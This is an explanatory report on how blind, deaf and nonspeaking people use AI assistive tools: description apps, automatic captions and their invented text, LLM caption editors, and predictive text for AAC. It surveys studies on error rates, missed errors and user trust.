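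Using an app instead of asking a person also means giving up some privacy. One of Dey's participants was wary at first of photographing things like cards, but did it more over time because "convenience kind of wins". Others valued asking family and friends for help less often, and some things are easier to show to a company than to a relative.

### How many errors users catch

Hong and Kacorri's app, URCam, could recognise 15 household products, including Coke and Diet Coke, two flavours of LaCroix sparkling water, and dill and oregano. Participants heard the list, then picked up the products in random order and photographed them. If the app returned "Don't know", they took another photo. Once it named a product, they judged whether the name was right and rated how sure they were. They then went through all 15 products again.

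The app was right 76 percent of the time. Participants caught an average of 49 percent of its errors. They caught 51 percent in the first round and 46 percent in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. They decided faster in the second round, taking 4.2 seconds compared with 6.8 in the first. Two rounds in one session can't show what people would learn over months.

Errors were easy to catch when the products felt different. One participant could tell diced tomatoes from chicken broth because the broth was more liquid. Touch was little help with Coke and Diet Coke, whose cans have the same shape, texture and weight. Another participant noticed a mistake only when the app called a second can of LaCroix apricot, because one of the two had to be mango.

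Participants were almost as confident when they missed an error as when they accepted a correct answer. They were certain or very certain in 84 percent of the cases where they accepted a wrong answer, and in 90 percent of those where they accepted a correct one. Afterwards, eight of the 12 disagreed that errors were hard to identify, but an error does not seem hard to identify to someone who never notices it.

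The 49 percent figure is a rough estimate. The sample was small, and participants differed widely, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points. Four participants were legally blind, and at least one of them used remaining vision to judge the answers. Look-alike products made the task harder, but knowing the full list of products made it easier.

URCam also gave only a short label, while current apps produce full descriptions. A description has more details that might sound wrong, but also more claims to check. Hong and Kacorri expected longer descriptions to make errors harder to detect.

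### How users decide whether to check

Hong and Kacorri asked about 20 cases in which a participant regularly used a particular app. In nine of them, the participant never verified the app's output. Some said that errors were easy to spot anyway, while others trusted the app, including one who said, "If it says it's a $5 bill, I believe it."

Adnin and Das identify four factors in this decision:

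- **Context:** People are more likely to check information for medical, financial, professional or public use than for personal use.
- **Stakes:** Within the same context, some details matter more. On a food label, an allergen or expiry date deserves more care than the amount of seasoning to add.
- **Verifiability:** People consider how much effort a check would take and whether a sighted person is available.
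- **Believability:** People often skip the check if nothing in the answer seems suspicious.

These factors can conflict. Someone may check a believable answer about medicine because the stakes are high, or accept a slightly odd description because nobody is around to ask.

Believability is the least reliable of the four, since it only catches errors that sound wrong. Adnin and Das found that even participants who were sceptical of chatbots tended to trust Be My AI, partly because its descriptions were so detailed. But a model can produce details that the photo doesn't support.

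Users who trust an app for what it does well can also come to trust it for what it does badly. In the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 91.8 percent of the initial photo descriptions contained nothing false, but 34.6 percent of participants' questions about text or graphics got an answer that was at least partly false. Someone who has heard dozens of good descriptions has little reason to expect the app to be so much worse at reading a label.

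Deciding which answers to check by what is at stake is more sensible. One of Sakib's participants double-checks anything about medicine but doesn't care whether a can is Coke or Pepsi. Dey's participants likewise preferred to ask a person about medical, financial and navigation questions. Dey and colleagues point out that this works only if users can tell in advance which answers will matter. For example, the difference between Coke and Diet Coke matters to someone with diabetes, though it is trivial to most people.

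### Blaming the photo

Users who do notice an error often blame themselves. Sakib and colleagues call this "self-blame bias". One participant described the problem as "garbage in, garbage out" and said the AI could not identify something because of bad lighting or because the camera was too close or too far away.

Adnin and Das found much the same. When a description was wrong, all of their participants first suspected a poor photo or an object that was hard to make out. One suggested that the cane and leash were swapped because the picture might have been turned around during upload. It had not been, and the researchers had supplied the photo, so the participant's camera work could not have caused the error either.

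Users often have good reason to suspect the photo, given how much flawed photos increased errors in the tests by Garg and colleagues. But a bad photo explains why the model lacked information, not why it still gave a definite answer.

Self-blame changes what the user learns from an error. Someone who blames the photo will try to take a better one next time, which may help, but will trust the model as much as before. They may also retake a photo that was already good enough. One of Alharbi's participants wondered whether the inaccuracies came from "my picture taking skills" or from the app. They couldn't tell without knowing what the camera had captured.

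Sakib and colleagues expect this problem to become more serious as assistants take on tasks with many steps. A user who wrongly blames their own instructions for an early mistake may let the assistant carry on. The usual checks, such as photographing an object from three angles, do not transfer well to tasks like scheduling. Calling a sighted person is also too late once the assistant has sent the message or made the purchase.

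### Exploring an image by touch

ImageExplorer gives users more evidence than a caption does. The user moves a finger across an image on a touchscreen and hears what is at each point. According to the University of Michigan, which offers the invention for licensing, the system has two layers, so a user who finds an object can then explore its parts. Audio cues guide the finger, and progress feedback helps the user avoid missing anything.

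Suppose a caption mentions a man walking a dog. A user who explores the picture and finds a man but no dog has a reason to doubt the caption. If they do find the dog, they also learn where it is relative to the man, which a short caption might leave out.

Kim and colleagues report that exploring images this way, instead of reading AI captions, made blind participants more sceptical towards AI errors. Greater scepticism does not necessarily mean better judgement, because a person who doubted every caption would miss no errors but would also get no use from the correct ones. The better measure is whether users reject more false captions without also rejecting more true ones.

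The university's claim that ImageExplorer enables "independent verification" of captions is too strong, because the labels under the user's finger also come from AI. Exploring the image can reveal a contradiction between the labels and the caption, but if both contain the same error, it will make the user more confident in that error. Exploration also takes longer than listening to a sentence, so it is better suited to studying a photo than to answering a quick question about a can.

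### How missed errors add up

Suppose a user hears 100 descriptions, of which 10 are wrong. If she catches half of the errors and never rejects a correct description, she accepts 95 descriptions, of which 5 are wrong. Her checks reduce the share of wrong descriptions from 10 percent to 5.3 percent.

Now suppose the errors are plausible, like a wrong dose, and she catches only one in ten. She accepts 99 descriptions, of which 9 (9.1 percent) are false, so her checks have made almost no difference. She also thinks better of the app, because she has noticed one mistake instead of five.

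If a share *e* of descriptions is wrong and the user catches a share *c* of the errors, the false share of what she accepts is *e*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *ec*). A model that makes fewer errors may therefore help her only slightly if the remaining errors are harder to catch. For example, if a new version makes half as many errors, but only plausible ones remain, 10 of 200 descriptions might be wrong and she might catch one. Then 9 of the 199 she accepts are false, or 4.5 percent, compared with 5.3 percent for the old version, whose errors were easier to catch.

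No study has measured a catch rate of one in ten, and the real rate surely varies by task. Hong and Kacorri's results allow a similar calculation for real users, who also sometimes rejected correct answers. On average, each participant accepted 25.5 of the app's answers, of which 3.67 were wrong. Their checks therefore reduced the share of wrong answers from about 24 percent of those the app gave to about 14 percent of those they accepted.

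### Skilled users still miss errors

Alharbi and colleagues see blind users as skilled judges of AI. They draw on the disability scholar Rosemarie Garland-Thomson, who argues that people gain expertise by dealing with a world that was not built for them. On this view, an app is useful partly because the blind user interprets its output, allows for its tendencies and decides what to believe.

The interviews support this. Participants knew that text recognition confuses "m" with "rn" and works poorly on colourful packaging. They advised new users to play with the apps, learn their strengths and weaknesses, and avoid testing them on anything where a wrong answer could do harm. Much of this skill is in choosing what to ask. Hong and Kacorri's test could not measure that, because the researchers chose the products and participants had to judge every answer.

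But knowing what mistakes an app tends to make does not tell a user whether a particular answer is wrong. Someone can know that the app confuses similar cans and still be unable to tell which one they are holding. Interviews also leave out errors that nobody discovered.

Most of Adnin and Das's participants believed that chatbots looked up answers on the internet, including some who used a version of ChatGPT that could not search it. Others thought the answers came from a huge database. These beliefs led them to expect reliable answers to factual questions.

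Users also need feedback to get better at spotting errors, and they get little of it when errors go unnoticed. One of Hong and Kacorri's participants learned of the mistakes she had missed only when sighted people pointed them out. One of Alharbi's participants learned about the colourful packaging by checking some of the AI's output with a sighted partner. If users ask for help only when an answer sounds wrong, they will learn little about the errors that sound right. Occasionally having someone check a few believable answers would give them a better idea of how often such answers are wrong.

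## How automatic captions are made, and why deaf readers miss their errors

Live captions leave deaf readers little time to look for errors. Mistakes made by captioning software also tend to be hard to spot, because the software favours text that reads like normal language.

### From sound to text

A speech recogniser first cuts the audio into slices of a few hundredths of a second and measures the energy at each pitch in each slice. A speech encoder then turns these measurements into lists of numbers, much as an image encoder does with parts of a photo.

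The sounds often fit several words, so the recogniser also has to judge which words are likely. Older systems did this with two separate scores:

P(words | audio) ∝ P(audio | words) × P(words)

The first score on the right measures how well the words fit the sound, and the second measures how common they are in ordinary language. Suppose a doctor says "loss of hair" through a mask. The audio might fit "hair" four times better than "hearing", but if "loss of hearing" is ten times as common as "loss of hair" in the training text, the system will write "hearing".

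Newer recognisers combine the two scores inside one model, so nobody can inspect them separately. *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) describes a common design, in which a connector network converts the encoder's output into a form a large language model can use. The language model then writes the caption piece by piece, guided by the audio and the words it has already written. If it relies too much on those earlier words, it can write something nobody said.

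The system also has to add punctuation, which often depends on what the speaker says next. *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (Thompson, Waller and colleagues, 2026) used a two-second delay to imitate live automatic captions with proper punctuation. The captions for one clip were well punctuated, but TikTok appeared as "TICK TOCK" in a sentence about a raccoon video with thirty million views.

Some systems then pass the text to a second language model for editing. *Empowering the Deaf and Hard of Hearing Community* (2024) explored this as a way to improve video captions. Such a model could easily change "tick tock" to "TikTok". But if it receives only the text, it can rely only on the recogniser's output and on which words are common, and it cannot check what the speaker said.

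### Garbled and fluent errors

Caption errors can be garbled, so that the sentence no longer makes sense, or fluent, so that it reads like something a person could well have said. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi et al., 2024) gives "orchestra violence" as an example of a garbled error. Most readers will work out that the speaker said "orchestra violins".

Language models are prone to fluent errors because of how they represent words. *Phoneme-First Prediction for LLM-Based Speech Recognition* (2026) points out that words with similar representations in a speech encoder sound alike, while words with similar representations in a language model may be related in meaning but sound quite different. A language model can therefore mistake the spoken word for another that fits the topic.

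*Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) has an example of each, from tests with noisy voice commands. A conventional recogniser turned "Heat down" into "Feet down". A language model that processed the speech directly got the general request right in another command but replaced "rap" with "rock". In *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2025), a language model combined several drafts of the same sentence, some from audio and some from lip reading. It wrote "december" for "november", although none of the drafts contained "december".

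A deaf patient would probably question "feet down" in a caption but not the wrong month for an appointment. Captions that confuse similar-sounding words can also read naturally, since "fifty" and "fifteen" both make sense before "milligrams".

### Speech that nobody spoke

Speech recognisers can also invent whole phrases. Koenecke and colleagues studied this in OpenAI's Whisper, using recordings of interviews with people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They ran 13,140 short clips through Whisper in April and May 2023, looked for text that changed between runs, and compared it with what the speaker had said.

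They found invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4 percent. In one, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper got most of this right, then added a sentence about combining softened butter in a large mixing bowl. On the second run, it instead added instructions about dipping sticks in egg wash. A reader would see either version as a sensible recipe.

The researchers judged 38 percent of the invented passages harmful. Some added violence, such as a "blood-soaked stroller" in a story about rescuing a cat. Others contained made-up names, family relationships or illnesses, or website addresses and thanks for watching. Invented text appeared in 1.7 percent of clips from speakers with aphasia and 1.2 percent of the other clips. Pauses probably explain part of the difference, since clips from speakers with aphasia contained much more silence or background noise.

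By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 of the 187 clips still produced invented text. The true rate in the original test may have been higher than 1.4 percent, because the method missed invented text that was the same both times.

Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 clips through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, found no comparable invented text, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had chosen those clips because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison would have missed any clips on which only the other services failed.

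Later work found the problem in other recognisers. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of Whisper and three Nvidia models on recordings of company earnings calls, using clips on which the models disagreed most. Annotators listened to 3,611 clips and found invented text in 21 to 44 percent of them, depending on the model. Because the audio was unusually difficult, these rates are far higher than would be expected for ordinary speech.

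Many of the invented words and phrases were short, such as "okay", "thank you" and "yes". These may be harmless at the end of an earnings call, but if a deaf patient asks whether to stop taking an old medicine and the captions show an invented "yes", the patient would take it as medical advice.

Fluency scores were little help in finding captions with invented text. Barański and colleagues used a language model to score how natural each caption was, then tested whether the scores could identify those captions. The scores reached at most 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Invented text also appeared in captions with a word error rate as low as 6.25 percent, or one wrong word in sixteen.

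*From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) put language models in roughly the position of a deaf reader by asking them to find text that Whisper had invented, using only the captions. Researchers scored the models with F1, which combines how much of the invented text a model finds with how often the text it flags is in fact invented. The best score was 58.7 percent when the model could compare the caption with a correct transcript, and it fell to 32.8 percent without one. Unlike the model, a deaf person can know the speaker and see the room, but also has to follow the conversation while looking for errors.

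### Recognisers built on language models

Recognisers built on large language models have the same problem. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on whispered speech, tested several on recordings that contained only noise. The correct caption was blank, but four existing systems wrote text for 25 to 36 percent of the files. The researchers' own model, trained to detect when the signal was uncertain, wrote text for 4.5 percent.

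Noise also matters when people are speaking. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) found little invented text on one set of speech recordings but rates of up to 20 percent on noisier phone calls. The figure is approximate because most of the hallucination labels came from automatic thresholds calibrated on a small set of human judgements.

*Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (Kuang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes failures that would be strange in an older recogniser. If a speaker mixes Chinese and English, the model may translate part of the sentence instead of transcribing it. If the speaker says "please translate", the model may follow the instruction instead of transcribing it. It may also repeat a phrase many times, or leave out most of what the speaker said. Readers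 will notice the repetition, but they can't tell from a short, tidy caption that most of the speech is missing.

Developers have made progress on the simplest case, which is audio without speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reduced the text Whisper invents for such audio by more than 80 percent, with no loss of accuracy on speech. It also says that reviewers can recognise and filter out most of the text invented during speech. That may be true of someone checking a transcript afterwards, but a deaf person in a live conversation has no time to review the captions and cannot check them against the audio.

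### When a second model edits the captions

Adding an editor can create new errors in captions that were already right. Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, measured how often this happens. They split any change in WER into three parts:

drop in WER = (words repaired − words damaged + insertions removed) / words spoken

An editor repairs a word when it corrects an error, and damages a word when it makes a correct one wrong. Suppose a doctor says 100 words, and editing does not change the number of insertions (extra words the doctor did not say). An editor that repairs three words and damages one lowers the word error rate (WER) by two percentage points. An editor that repairs twelve and damages ten lowers it by the same amount, but leaves the reader with ten new errors where the captions had been correct.

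The researchers mainly tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that accepts both text and audio. It corrected its own first draft in one test and the output of a separate recogniser in another, each with and without the audio. The table shows the percentage of error-free transcripts in which it introduced at least one error.

| Speech | Own draft, no audio | Own draft, with audio | Recogniser's output, no audio | Recogniser's output, with audio |
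|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Russian | 31.9 | 2.6 | 18.1 | 2.6 |
| Russian audiobooks | 16.3 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| English medical dictation | 12.8 | 2.3 | 13.8 | 6.9 |

In the medical test, the first draft correctly said "loss of hair". Gemini changed this to "loss of hearing" when it didn't have the audio, but left it alone when it did. A patient might complain of either, so a reader of the edited text would have no reason to question it.

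Overall word error rate (WER) does not show this damage clearly. When Gemini corrected its own medical drafts, its WER was about the same with and without the audio, even though access to the audio reduced damage by 1.72 percentage points. With the audio, the model also repaired fewer words and left more insertions in place. Many of those insertions were only spacing differences, such as "post operative" for "postoperative", which would hardly trouble a reader.

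The WER also stays the same when one wrong word replaces another. The recogniser wrote "oxyconosol" for oxiconazole, an antifungal drug. Gemini, which didn't have the audio, changed this to "oxycontin", the name of an opioid painkiller. A patient might have asked how to spell "oxyconosol", but would have less reason to question "oxycontin", because it is a real drug that a doctor could prescribe.

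The study has several limits. The instructions differed as well as the audio, because a model has to be told when it has no audio. The text-only instructions were stricter about making changes, which should have reduced damage, so they probably don't explain the higher damage. Some of the "broken" transcripts differed only in spelling, and the two sets of natural recordings started with few error-free transcripts. The highest figure, 31.9 percent, comes from synthetic speech.

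Other models behaved differently. Voxtral, an open model that rarely changed anything, did not consistently do less damage when it had the audio. GPT Audio, an OpenAI model, added errors to 21.3 and 31.4 percent of error-free transcripts in two of the three sets, even with the audio. The results are good evidence that a text-only editor can do a lot of hidden damage, but the amount depends on the model and its instructions.

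### Why trust ratings don't measure accuracy

When readers rate captions, they can't account for fluent errors they don't notice. In mock medical visits run by Hughes and colleagues, patients trusted the captions in 26 of 29 visits, and in 26 they found them easy to watch while talking to the doctor. Most patients rated three visits each, and the trust count includes visits in which they trusted the captions only somewhat.

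A 66-year-old woman's visit had the highest word error rate, 22.8 percent, and the least accurate captions overall. She said the system was more accurate than her usual phone captions and that, after a few lines, she "stopped even thinking about it".

She may still have understood everything that mattered, but the researchers did not test patients' understanding, for example by asking them to repeat the doctor's instructions. Another participant felt confident that "nothing important was missed", but she could not have known this from the captions.

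The patients were also comparing the captions with having none, and without them they would have struggled to follow their masked doctors at all. Nine of the ten used words such as "reassured", "relaxed" or "comfortable" to describe how the system made them feel. That benefit is a good reason to offer captions in clinics, but it doesn't show whether the captions had the right drug or dose.

Thompson and colleagues found a similar gap in a survey of 216 regular caption users, most of them deaf or hard of hearing. Ratings of live television captions fell fairly consistently as WER rose, with a correlation of −0.69, but the correlation for automatic captions was only −0.39. The automatic captions varied less in accuracy, which would weaken the correlation, but fluent errors could also weaken it.

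An editing model could widen the gap. If it replaces garbled words with plausible wrong ones, readers will probably trust the captions more, although they are no more accurate.

### Keeping the editor close to the audio

The most direct remedy is to give the editor the audio. In the medical test by Kudryavtsev and colleagues, the separate recogniser had transcribed "seizure" as "see you soon". Gemini corrected this when it had the audio, but the text-only version left it unchanged, as its instructions required. With audio, the share of words Gemini repaired in the recogniser's output rose from 2.06 to 3.31 percent, though the difference in instructions may account for part of the increase.

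Audio can also make an editing model too cautious. Gemini correctly changed "forxa" to "forxiga", the name of a diabetes drug, when it worked without audio, but kept "forxa" when it had the recording. The researchers suggest using audio mainly when a different system produced the draft, because a model that processes the same recording twice may gain no new information.

A person can also edit the captions. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) argue in *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* that captioning services need humans until automatic captions are reliably accessible. A hearing colleague at a meeting could correct a name the software got wrong, if they can type while following the discussion.

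Any editor has to be quick. In the survey by Thompson and colleagues, a two-second delay lowered the average quality rating of automatic captions from 5.20 to 4.81 out of 7. Live television's longer delays, typically 7 to 12 seconds, lowered ratings from 5.09 to 3.66. One participant preferred incomplete captions that kept up with the speaker over better ones that lagged.

Developers can instead make the recogniser rely more on the audio. Kuang and colleagues' method considers only words at least 55 percent as likely as the model's first choice, then picks the one that best fits the audio. They tested it on 8,800 cases in which a recogniser had translated speech, followed it as an instruction, repeated it or deleted it. The method appeared to fix 3,997 of them, but only 28.8 percent of those became faithful transcripts. About half became ordinary recognition errors, which are perhaps less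 serious.

Another remedy is to edit only where the recogniser's confidence was low. Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition*, tested this on people with conditions such as Parkinson's disease and cerebral palsy, whose speech is often transcribed wrongly. They calculated a confidence score for each word from how the recogniser distributed probability among the candidates. The score is close to 1 when one candidate has nearly all the probability and close to 0 when many are equally likely.

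They then trained a language model to use these scores. For example, given "HOW[1.00] MANY[0.85] RAFELLES[0.61]", it learned to output "HOW MANY REFILLS". The table compares the word error rate (WER) of this approach with those of simpler approaches.

| Speech | No editing | Edit everything | Edit only if a word scores low | Show the editor every score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that many speakers read | 15.64 | 4.69 | 4.55 | 4.95 |
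| Individual commands and spontaneous speech | 9.94 | 10.56 | 9.87 | 9.48 |
| A different set of speakers and recordings | 10.83 | 20.01 | 10.73 | 10.58 |

All the editors did well on sentences that many speakers had read, probably because the same sentences appeared in their training data. On unfamiliar recordings, editing everything nearly doubled the WER. One speaker said that a bear cub "teased" his papa, and the recogniser got it right with a confidence of 0.99. The editor without confidence scores changed "teased" to "asked", which was far more common in its training data, while the editor with scores kept "teased".

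Confidence scores mostly prevented the editing from doing damage here. On the unfamiliar recordings, the best result was only 0.25 percentage points better than no editing, and the researchers reported the settings that worked best on the test.

The scores can also be wrong. In another sentence, the recogniser transcribed "trading" as "trained" with a confidence of 0.96, and gave the correct word "apple" a lower score of 0.93. The editor fixed "trained" anyway, but under a strict rule to change only the least certain words, it would have considered "apple" first.

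## How predictive text works for nonspeaking people, and how it changes what they say

Predictive text guesses what an AAC user is about to say. A wrong guess takes effort to fix, and a plausible one can change what the user decides to say.

### How slow typing limits conversation

People usually speak at 125 to 185 words a minute, while AAC users often manage 12 to 18, according to *Why So Serious?* (Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues, 2025). *‘What I Think about When I Type about Talking’* (Waller, Griffiths and Kristensson, 2025) gives typical speeds of 8 to 10 words a minute for people who type with one finger, a mouse or their eyes. Switch scanning, in which the user moves through letters or words and selects them with a switch, averages about 1.7 words a minute.

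In *I, Robot?*, Tobias Weinberg's typed messages averaged 8.5 words. A speaker could say that much in about three seconds. Typing a message of that length takes 34 seconds at 15 words a minute and five minutes at 1.7 words a minute. Waller and colleagues note that a pause of more than three seconds creates an awkward silence.

Slow typing changes what people say even without AI. One AAC user interviewed for *Why So Serious?* said she sometimes had to give up what she wanted to say because it was too long. Good predictions could make typing fast enough for her to say it.

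### From the next letter to the whole reply

Prediction methods differ in how much of the message the system writes.

| Method | What the user enters | What the system adds |
|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Every letter | Nothing, but likely letters become easier to select |
| Next word | The start of a word or sentence | The rest of the word, or the next one |
| Abbreviation expansion | The first letter of each word | The other letters |
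| Keyword expansion | A few words | The rest of the sentence |
| Whole reply | Nothing, or a topic or intention | All the words |

Some interfaces adjust the keyboard based on which letters are likely to come next. Dasher, for example, gives likelier letters larger targets. The RSVP Keyboard flashes letters on a screen and checks the user's brain signals for a response. It combines this evidence with how likely each letter is to come next.

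Large language models predict whole words or pieces of words, so Gaines and Vertanen (2025), in *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication*, had to convert the models' predictions into predictions of single letters. Suppose a user has typed "th", and the model gives "thanks" a probability of 30 percent, "that" 20 percent and "the" 10 percent. If no other prediction fits what the user has typed, the next letter has a 50/60, or 83 percent, chance of being "a" and a 17 percent chance of being "e".

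An older model designed for AAC had an average uncertainty equivalent to choosing between 2.55 equally likely letters. The best large language model tested reduced this to 2.20. A much smaller model trained on conversational text reduced it to 2.10 and could plausibly run on a user's own device. Crowdworkers wrote the test messages, so the results may differ for AAC users.

Predicting the next word saves more keystrokes, but the user has to look for the right one. AAC software usually puts its predictions in a row above the keyboard, and Waller and colleagues point out that a slow typist may keep looking up and find nothing suitable. A11y Paradise's *User Interaction with Word Prediction*, a summary of one experiment, reports that participants felt less tired with better predictions and warns that poor predictions can train people to ignore the feature.

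Waller, who uses AAC when people have trouble understanding her speech, has tested a different design since 2019. Her team's prototype, GenieTalk, shows each predicted word next to the letter the user would press for it. It also offers sentences the user has spoken before. For example, she can keep the first five words of "I went home last night in a taxi" and type a new ending. She said of GenieTalk, "This is the first time I feel like I'm communicating with my voice". This is one person's opinion of a system she helped design, but GenieTalk shows that a system can save typing by reusing the user's own words.

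*Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2024) describes SpeakFaster, which turns the first letters of words into full sentences. If the user types "ishpitb", it offers five options, one of which may be "I saw him play in the bedroom". If the closest option says "backyard" instead of "bedroom", the user can select "backyard" and see other words beginning with "b". They can also add a few letters, such as "bedr", to guide the next set of options.

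Initials determine the number and order of words in a phrase, but not its meaning. SpeakFaster shortens a contraction to its first letter, so "icc" fits both "I can come" and "I can't come". A user who reads the options quickly could easily miss the difference.

Keyword input leaves more of the message to the system. KWickChat writes a sentence from a few of the user's words, some personal details, and the other person's side of the conversation. "Party" and "Saturday" could produce either an acceptance or a refusal of an invitation.

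Other systems need even less typing. With COMPA, the user marks part of the conversation and chooses an intention, and the system suggests how to begin. An app from Lingraphica, an AAC company, generates whole replies, which the user can guide with keywords. Lingraphica first tried the app with 13 people with communication impairments, selected for strong comprehension and reading, so their experience may not apply to people who would find the suggestions harder to check.

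These systems often rely on speech recognition to follow the conversation. If the recogniser mishears a question, the suggested replies may not fit what was asked. Systems could also use a camera or identify who is speaking, but Frisch and colleagues say researchers still need to find out whether AAC users, or the people around them, would want this.

### How much time abbreviations save

Cai and colleagues first simulated a user who made no mistakes. SpeakFaster saved 65.7 percent of keystrokes, compared with 48.2 percent for Google's predictive keyboard. That is about 36 percent more, although the paper's summary gives the figure as 57 percent. The model identified about two-thirds of the messages from only the first letter of each word and the earlier conversation. Without the conversation, that share fell by about half.

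Two men with ALS, a disease that gradually causes paralysis, then tested the system. Both typed with their eyes. The table shows their speeds in words a minute.

| User and task | Usual keyboard | SpeakFaster | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab user, scripted messages | 4.05 | 6.54 | 61% |
| Lab user, his own messages | 4.37 | 6.38 | 46% |
| Field user, his own messages | 8.1 | 10.4 | 29% |

The lab user's gain with his own messages was not statistically significant. The field user's result compares 27 phrases from test conversations with six months of everyday typing, so the type of conversation may explain some of the difference. Still, an extra two or three words a minute is a large gain for someone who types four words a minute.

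The lab user needed about 13 seconds to choose the right sentence in the scripted task and 21 seconds when writing his own messages. Using the suggestions was still worthwhile because each keypress took him 3.5 to 5 seconds. The researchers also tested SpeakFaster with 19 people who did not use AAC and typed on a phone by hand. They were 13 percent faster with scripted messages but 10 percent slower with their own. Their keypresses took only about half a second, so reading the options used up most of the time they saved by typing less.

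Scientific American notes that many people find it slower to assess and rewrite suggested text than to write from scratch. For someone who types with their eyes, it can be much faster to accept a suggestion, even one that isn't quite what they meant.

### When every suggestion says yes

Suppose a friend invites an eye-gaze typist to a party. The typist wants to say "No thanks, I don't enjoy parties", but her app offers "I'd love to come", "Sounds great, what time?" and "Yes please, can I bring anything?"

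The table counts one selection for each character she types, one for choosing a suggestion and one for speaking the message. It assumes four seconds per selection, about as long as Cai's lab user took to press a key.

| What she does | Message | Selections | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the first suggestion | I'd love to come | 2 | 8 seconds |
| Types a short refusal | No thanks | 10 | 40 seconds |
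| Keeps "I'd love to" and types a new ending | I'd love to next time | 12 | 48 seconds |
| Types what she meant | No thanks, I don't enjoy parties | 33 | 2 minutes 12 seconds |

She probably won't agree to go to a party just to save two minutes. The edited suggestion is more tempting because it lets her decline this party, sounds friendly and takes about a third as long as her own sentence. But her friend would take it to mean that she would like another invitation. "No thanks" is slightly quicker and closer to what she means, but she may worry it sounds rude.

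She can still refuse, but with this app a friendly refusal takes 33 selections and a friendly acceptance takes two. If one of the three suggestions had been a friendly refusal, it would also have taken two. With abbreviation expansion, she could type "nt,idep" and choose her sentence in nine selections, provided it was among the options.

These counts are hypothetical. Word prediction would reduce the typing, and reading the suggestions would add time. But AAC users already face a similar choice with stored phrases. Waller and colleagues describe it as a choice between using text that is "good enough" and rewriting it from scratch.

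### Giving up control to save time

Valencia, Cave and colleagues (2023), in *The less I type, the better*, asked 12 AAC users to try live suggestions from a language model. The system extended short replies, answered questions about the user's life and helped users ask for assistance. Participants believed it could save time and physical and mental effort, but they wanted the phrases to reflect their own style.

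In *Stephanie Valencia Explores How Large Language Models Can Accommodate People with Disabilities*, Borgula (2023) reports that the system's suggestions could make people sound too formal and show less of their personality. Participants also worried about where the system would store personal information. Valencia told Borgula that AAC users "really take pride in the authorship of their words".

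The trade-off between speed and authorship changes when the user has only a few seconds to reply. For *Why So Serious?*, researchers interviewed seven AAC users about humour, and six said that a joke has to come quickly to work. One said that humour helps "to get people to see that I am a person". A system that gets a joke out in time can therefore help its user a lot, even if the user did not write every word.

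The researchers built four joke-writing interfaces and tested them with five of the interviewees in role-played conversations. One interface let users choose part of the conversation to joke about. Another let them choose keywords, and a third also let them choose associations with those keywords. The fourth, Full-auto, suggested a joke without user input.

Two participants liked Full-auto best because it was simple. When a researcher asked one of them what she thought of pineapple on pizza, she let the AI answer that it was "like a funky dance party in your mouth". This surprised the researchers, because the question was about her own taste. She said of the system's suggestions, "It matched my intentions and also influenced it".

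Another participant kept more control. They asked Full-auto for a new joke at least 24 times but used only three of its suggestions, and edited all three. Otherwise they read the suggestions and then typed their own jokes.

The researchers concluded that AAC users will give up some control when timing is critical. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Only four people tried Full-auto, and one of them ignored its suggestions, probably because his eye-gaze keyboard covered them.

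Participants rated the interface that let them choose part of the conversation best for both timing and matching their intentions, so more control did not always make people feel slower. They could go straight to the remark they wanted to joke about instead of waiting for a suitable suggestion. However, two of them found it hard to scroll through the conversation with a joystick or their eyes.

All five participants made a joke with the keyword interface. The study did not compare the prototypes with participants' usual devices, so we can't tell how many more successful jokes, if any, the prototypes helped them make.

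### Living with a personalised model

Training a model on the user's own messages can make its suggestions sound more like the user. Weinberg recorded 19,764 of his messages over seven months and used most of them to train a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. Over the next three months, he wrote 6,564 messages with the app and accepted 153 suggestions. Each accepted suggestion added 7.5 words on average, though most often just one. He could choose to accept just the first part of a suggestion, but he accepted 114 of the 153 in full.

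The model could mix Spanish and English as he does, and it was good at explaining his research. During one visit to a technology company, he accepted nine suggestions in full, adding 74 words. He felt they helped him "shine" in front of people he had just met.

It was less useful when he was in a hurry or the subject was unpredictable. At the airport, late for a flight, he rejected all 130 suggestions. While helping a friend fix some code, he accepted two and rejected 738.

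The project changed how he spoke before the model had suggested anything. Within two weeks of starting to record his messages, he noticed he was avoiding swearing, dark jokes and gossip with the doorman. Once he went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbour, because he did not want the complaint recorded. Weinberg and colleagues point out that such self-censorship affects humour and other personal ways of speaking, which a personalised model most needs to learn. The model's training data was therefore more guarded than his usual speech even before the team filtered it.

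Later, the model suggested private details in the wrong settings. When he started to tell someone about his family history, it completed the story with accurate details that he had mentioned only once or twice in seven months. It also suggested text about his religious background while he introduced himself in an academic setting and while he chatted with a labmate about the weekend.

Rejecting these suggestions did not fully solve the problem, because people often read his screen as he typed and could see a private detail before he had decided whether to share it. The researchers explain this with contextual integrity, the idea that privacy depends on whether sharing information suits the setting. Something he would tell a close friend may be out of place at work. More accurate suggestions would not help, since the details were already true.

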